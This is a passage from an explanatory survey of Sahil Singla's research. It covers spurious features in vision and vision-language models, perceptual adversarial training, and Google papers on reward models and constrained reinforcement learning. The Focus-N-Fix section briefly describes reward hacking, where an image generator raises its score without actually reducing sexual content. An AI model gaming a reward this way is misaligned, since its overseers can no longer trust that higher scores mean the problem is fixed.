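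The choice of test can also change which models look reliable, as with CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. When researchers added noise to the surroundings of objects in Salient ImageNet-1M, CLIP transformers depended on those surroundings more than any other kind of model did. In the detailed results of *Spuriosity Rankings*, which used unaltered photographs, CLIP did better than expected when the spurious features were missing, though the paper's introduction says the reverse. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark for spurious features can do badly on another, so a repair that works on one of these datasets may not work elsewhere.

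### Spurious features in newer models

Feizi's group has since tested models that take images and text as input and produce text. Moayeri took part in this work, but Singla did not. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) note that the neuron-based method had found no spurious features for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet classes. They replaced the neurons and human judges with a language model that suggests objects that often appear beside the target and an object detector that finds photographs with and without those objects.

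They then asked each model whether the target was in the image. On a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects when the spurious feature was present and 67.6% when it was absent. With the feature present, it was also 26 times as likely to report an object that was not there. Warning a model about the feature in the prompt made little difference.

For each object, the team kept only the spurious feature with the largest effect, so these results apply to strong spurious features. All five models they tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the effect in the strongest current models is uncertain.

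*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) describes tests of classifiers on datasets with deliberately planted spurious features, such as a link between gender and hair colour. Conventionally trained models still focused on the hair, while models trained with guidance from language focused more on the face. So standard training still picks up such shortcuts when they are available, but these tests do not measure how often the shortcuts occur in ordinary data.

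### Experiments on adversarial perturbations

Singla's remaining experimental papers deal with deliberate attacks. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) found that some subgroups were more easily fooled than others in almost every case, both on the CIFAR images and two collections of faces. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Vasu Singla, Sahil Singla and colleagues (2021) found that low-curvature activation functions also reduce overfitting on unaltered images.

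In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) used a neural network as a stand-in for human vision. They measured how different two images look by passing both through the network and comparing its internal activations. Their defence, perceptual adversarial training, trains on images altered so that this difference stays small.

To check the distance against human judgement, they showed Mechanical Turk workers an original photograph and an altered one for a second each, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. The correlation between the network's distance and the share of workers who noticed a difference was 0.94. That correlation compares averages for each type and strength of attack, so the distance could still differ from human judgement on individual images.

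They then tested the defence on 100 ImageNet classes against five unfamiliar attacks. Two limit how much the pixel values change, one by straight-line distance and the other by the largest change to any single value. The other three bend the image slightly, shift its colours or alter its JPEG compression. The classifier withstood all five attacks on 32.5% of photographs. The next best classifier, which was trained against attacks limited by straight-line distance, did so on 12.3%.

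The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where they used four of the attacks. The best version of their defence scored 27.8%, compared with 21.4% for a model trained directly against all four. That model also took four times as long to train.

The defence lowered standard accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes to 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary model. Laidlaw and his coauthors also designed a stronger attack that searches for changes within the same perceptual distance, and it cut the defended classifier's accuracy to 2.4%. The defence helps against several unfamiliar attacks, but it is far from resisting every change that people would fail to notice.

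## Published work at Google on human feedback and reinforcement learning

The bibliography dblp lists four papers under a separate entry for a Sahil Singla at Google, and an email address links that entry to the Maryland graduate. *Spuriosity Rankings*, which he worked on at Maryland, lists both Google and Maryland as his affiliations and gives a Google email address for him. *e-COP* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024), one of the four papers, gives the same address, so that paper is certainly his.

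The other three papers do not give an address for him. Two are about image generation and are almost certainly Singla's, because Deepak Ramachandran of Google, a coauthor of e-COP, also co-wrote both. The third, on satellite photographs, shares no author with the rest except Singla, but it is very probably his too, based on his name, his employer and dblp's grouping. His affiliation on that paper, from May 2024, is Google Research, while on the others, from June 2024 onwards, it is Google DeepMind, so he may have changed units around then.

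Singla was first author of most of his Maryland papers but none of these four, so credit for the results belongs to the teams. The papers may also show only part of his work at Google, since companies do not publish everything their researchers do. None of the four, for example, is about the "thinking" language models he mentions on his home page.

### Satellite photographs of disaster damage

The paper closest to his doctorate, *Robust Disaster Assessment from Aerial Imagery Using Text-to-Image Synthetic Data* (Kalluri, Lee and colleagues, 2024), is about classifiers that do badly when conditions change. They detect damaged buildings by comparing photographs of a place before and after a disaster. They often fail in a new region or on a new type of disaster, and labelled photographs of the new damage take time to collect. Singla is fourth of seven authors, and the first author, Tarun Kalluri,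 was an intern at Google.

The team used an image generator to add damage to the middle of photographs taken in the new region before the disaster. The prompts also supplied the labels, so nobody had to label the results by hand. The team trained the classifier on real photographs of other disasters and then retrained only its last layer on the synthetic ones. Other researchers had developed last-layer retraining to counter spurious features, and Singla's Maryland group had used it for the same purpose.

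They scored the classifier out of 100 on a measure that combines how much of the damage it finds with how often the damage it reports is real. The average score across a collection of disasters from around the world rose from 25.27 to 54.40. It rose from 18.96 to 78.70 for a tornado but only from 29.69 to 32.10 for a wildfire. The team also used real photographs from the new disaster to decide when to stop training, and found this crucial. Rescuers would not have those photographs in the first hours, so the gains in practice may be smaller.

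### How people's ratings train an image generator

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time, guided by a text prompt. Engineers often adjust a trained model by asking people to rate or compare images, training a reward model to predict their judgements, and then training the diffusion model to make images that the reward model scores highly.

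In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the last step trains the generator by trial and error. Other methods calculate directly how each adjustment to the generator would change the reward. Either way, if the reward model's scores differ from what people want, the generator learns the wrong thing.

### One rating or many

Reward models usually learn from coarse feedback, such as a thumbs up or a single score for each image. A single score doesn't show why an image was rated high or low, since an image can be beautiful and still leave out half the prompt. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-grained feedback, which scores several qualities separately, produces a better reward model. Singla is 13th of 18 authors.

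They used about 5,000 images that DALL-E and Stable Diffusion had generated from more than 1,300 prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for a particular use, such as a phone background or a T-shirt, and the team averaged these ratings into one score. AI models produced the fine-grained scores, which covered eight qualities of the image, such as distortion, brightness and humor, and four kinds of match with the prompt: objects, adjectives, actions and relations.

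The coarse reward model predicted the overall human rating directly, while the fine-grained ones predicted up to 12 separate qualities and combined them using learned weights. The coarse model predicted people's ratings of new images better and needed far fewer labels. Adding the scores for matching the prompt helped the fine-grained model, but it still did worse than the coarse one.

The team assumed that every label costs the same, which probably overstates the cost of fine-grained feedback. In a later task, people took 52.7 seconds on average to choose the better of two images overall. Answering the eight questions about separate qualities took 186.4 seconds in total, about 3.5 times as long rather than the eight times that the assumption implies.

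That later task tested how well the reward models could pick out good images from a generator. The team generated new images and selected 194 pairs on which the coarse and fine-grained models strongly disagreed, and three people judged each pair. The coarse model's advantage disappeared, as its choice received 25.6% of the votes and the fine-grained model's choice 24.9%, while the other 49.5% were "unsure". People were unsure more often than that for five of the eight separate qualities, including 98.6% of the time for "funny".

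The first result may have occurred because the team chose qualities that people did not care about. To test this, they replaced the human ratings with labels from a decision tree, which marked each image good or bad based on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic according to the AI scores. A reward model trained on exactly these three qualities did better than one trained only on the good-or-bad label. Adding the other qualities helped little, and a model trained only on qualities outside the tree did much worse.

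The design of this second experiment favours fine-grained feedback, because the same AI scores provide both the training labels and the right answer. The experiment shows that such feedback can help when researchers know which qualities matter, which they usually do not with real people.

The first experiment is also weak evidence against fine-grained feedback from people, because AI models gave the separate scores and may have judged the images differently than people would. Collins and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation, and say their way of combining the scores may also have been too simple.

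### Repairing only the faulty part of an image

Training a generator to raise one score can make it worse in other ways. For example, a generator trained to produce less sexual content may start to ignore parts of the prompt. It may also raise the score without reducing that content, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Focus-N-Fix* (Xing, Saha et al., 2025) reduced these side effects by discouraging changes outside the faulty part of the image. Each round of training has four steps. Xiaoying Xing, Avinab Saha and Junfeng He are joint first authors, and Singla is eighth of 12. Xing and Saha were interns at Google, and the paper lists Junfeng He, Susan Hao and Deepak Ramachandran as leading contributors.

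1. The original generator makes an image from a prompt and a sample of random noise.
2. A detector marks the faulty region, such as a hand with distorted fingers.
3. The generator in training makes its own image from the same prompt and the same noise.
4. A reward model scores the new image, and the training program subtracts a penalty for any change outside the marked region.

The generator learns to maximise

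reward − β‖(1 − M) ⊙ (I₀ − I)‖

where I₀ is the original image, I is the new one, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. M is 1 inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere, so changes inside the region cost nothing. The number β sets the price of changes outside it.

The detector can be either a model that predicts where people would see a fault or a saliency map from an ordinary classifier. Singla had studied saliency maps in his first paper at Maryland. The detector is needed only during training.

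The team tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator that tends to produce sexual images from innocent prompts. For each of two faults, sexual content and visible defects, they chose 100 prompts on which the original generator had failed. Eleven people compared each new image with the original, and the team counted the new image as better or worse only if the votes differed by a clear margin. The table compares Focus-N-Fix with DRaFT, which trains the generator in the same way but without the penalty. "Other qualities" means how well the image matches the prompt and, in the tests on sexual content, visible defects.

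| Fault | Method | Fault improved | Fault worsened | Other qualities worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Focus-N-Fix | 69% | 1% | 26% |
| Sexual content | DRaFT | 59% | 11% | 52% |
| Visible defects | Focus-N-Fix | 56% | 7% | 7% |
| Visible defects | DRaFT | 54% | 23% | 23% |

For visible defects, Focus-N-Fix improved barely more images than DRaFT but damaged far fewer. The team also restricted changes to the faulty region in a method that steers the generator without retraining it. In tests on sexual content, this cut the share of images whose other qualities got worse from 42% to 27%, so the restriction itself seems to explain much of the benefit.

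The team chose prompts on which the original generator failed, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary prompts. They therefore ran a separate test on 1,632 general prompts and automatically scored how well each image matched its prompt. Focus-N-Fix lowered this score significantly less than DRaFT did in several categories, including prompts about where objects should be. The method only works on faults with a location, so it cannot mark a poor style, and it has trouble with missing objects.

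### Reinforcement learning with a limit on cost

Focus-N-Fix discourages side effects but sets no upper limit on them. Constrained reinforcement learning does set a limit. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and the aim is to find the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected total reward, C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. For an image generator, the reward could be people's approval and the cost could be a score for violent content.

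Akhil Agnihotri of the University of Southern California and three colleagues, including Singla, designed the e-COP algorithm for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, such as generating an image with a diffusion model. Agnihotri is the paper's first author and Singla its last. Most earlier algorithms were designed for tasks that continue indefinitely, where the best rule for choosing actions can stay the same throughout. When a task has a fixed end, the best action also depends on how much time is left. For example, a robot with two steps left gains nothing from a detour that would help only after ten.

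The algorithm improves a policy in small updates, so it needs to compare each new policy with the old one. The team proved that the difference in their total reward is a sum over the steps of the task. Each term is the average advantage of the new policy's actions, or how much better they are than what the old policy would do on average in the same situation at the same step. The algorithm can therefore use estimates from the old policy to guide the next update.

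The simple approach of penalising the policy whenever its cost exceeds the limit makes training unstable there, because the penalty switches on suddenly. The team added a smoother penalty that begins when the predicted cost comes within λ/β of the limit, where λ is the current weight on the limit and β is the strength of the smoothing. If λ is 10, β is 5 and the limit is 25, the penalty starts at a cost of 23. After each episode, the algorithm raises λ if the cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below.

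They proved that, when λ and β are large enough, the penalized problem has the same solutions as the original problem with a strict limit. But the algorithm they ran uses approximations, such as assuming that the new policy will encounter the same situations as the old one, so the theorem does not guarantee that a trained policy stays within the limit.

They compared e-COP with seven other algorithms on eight simulated control tasks, such as moving a robot towards a goal, and ran each task five times. e-COP's average cost was within the limit on all eight. Among the algorithms that stayed within the limit on a given task, e-COP earned the most reward on five tasks and the second most on three. IPO was the only other algorithm to stay within every limit, and it earned less reward than e-COP on all eight tasks.

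Some of these averages are very uncertain because each task had only five runs. On one task with a limit of 75, the average cost was 71.3 with a margin of error of 26.9, so the true average could easily be above the limit. The limit also applies to expected cost, so a policy can meet it on average and still exceed it in individual episodes.

The team suggests using e-COP to add safety limits to RLHF for language and diffusion models, but they tested it only on simulated control tasks.
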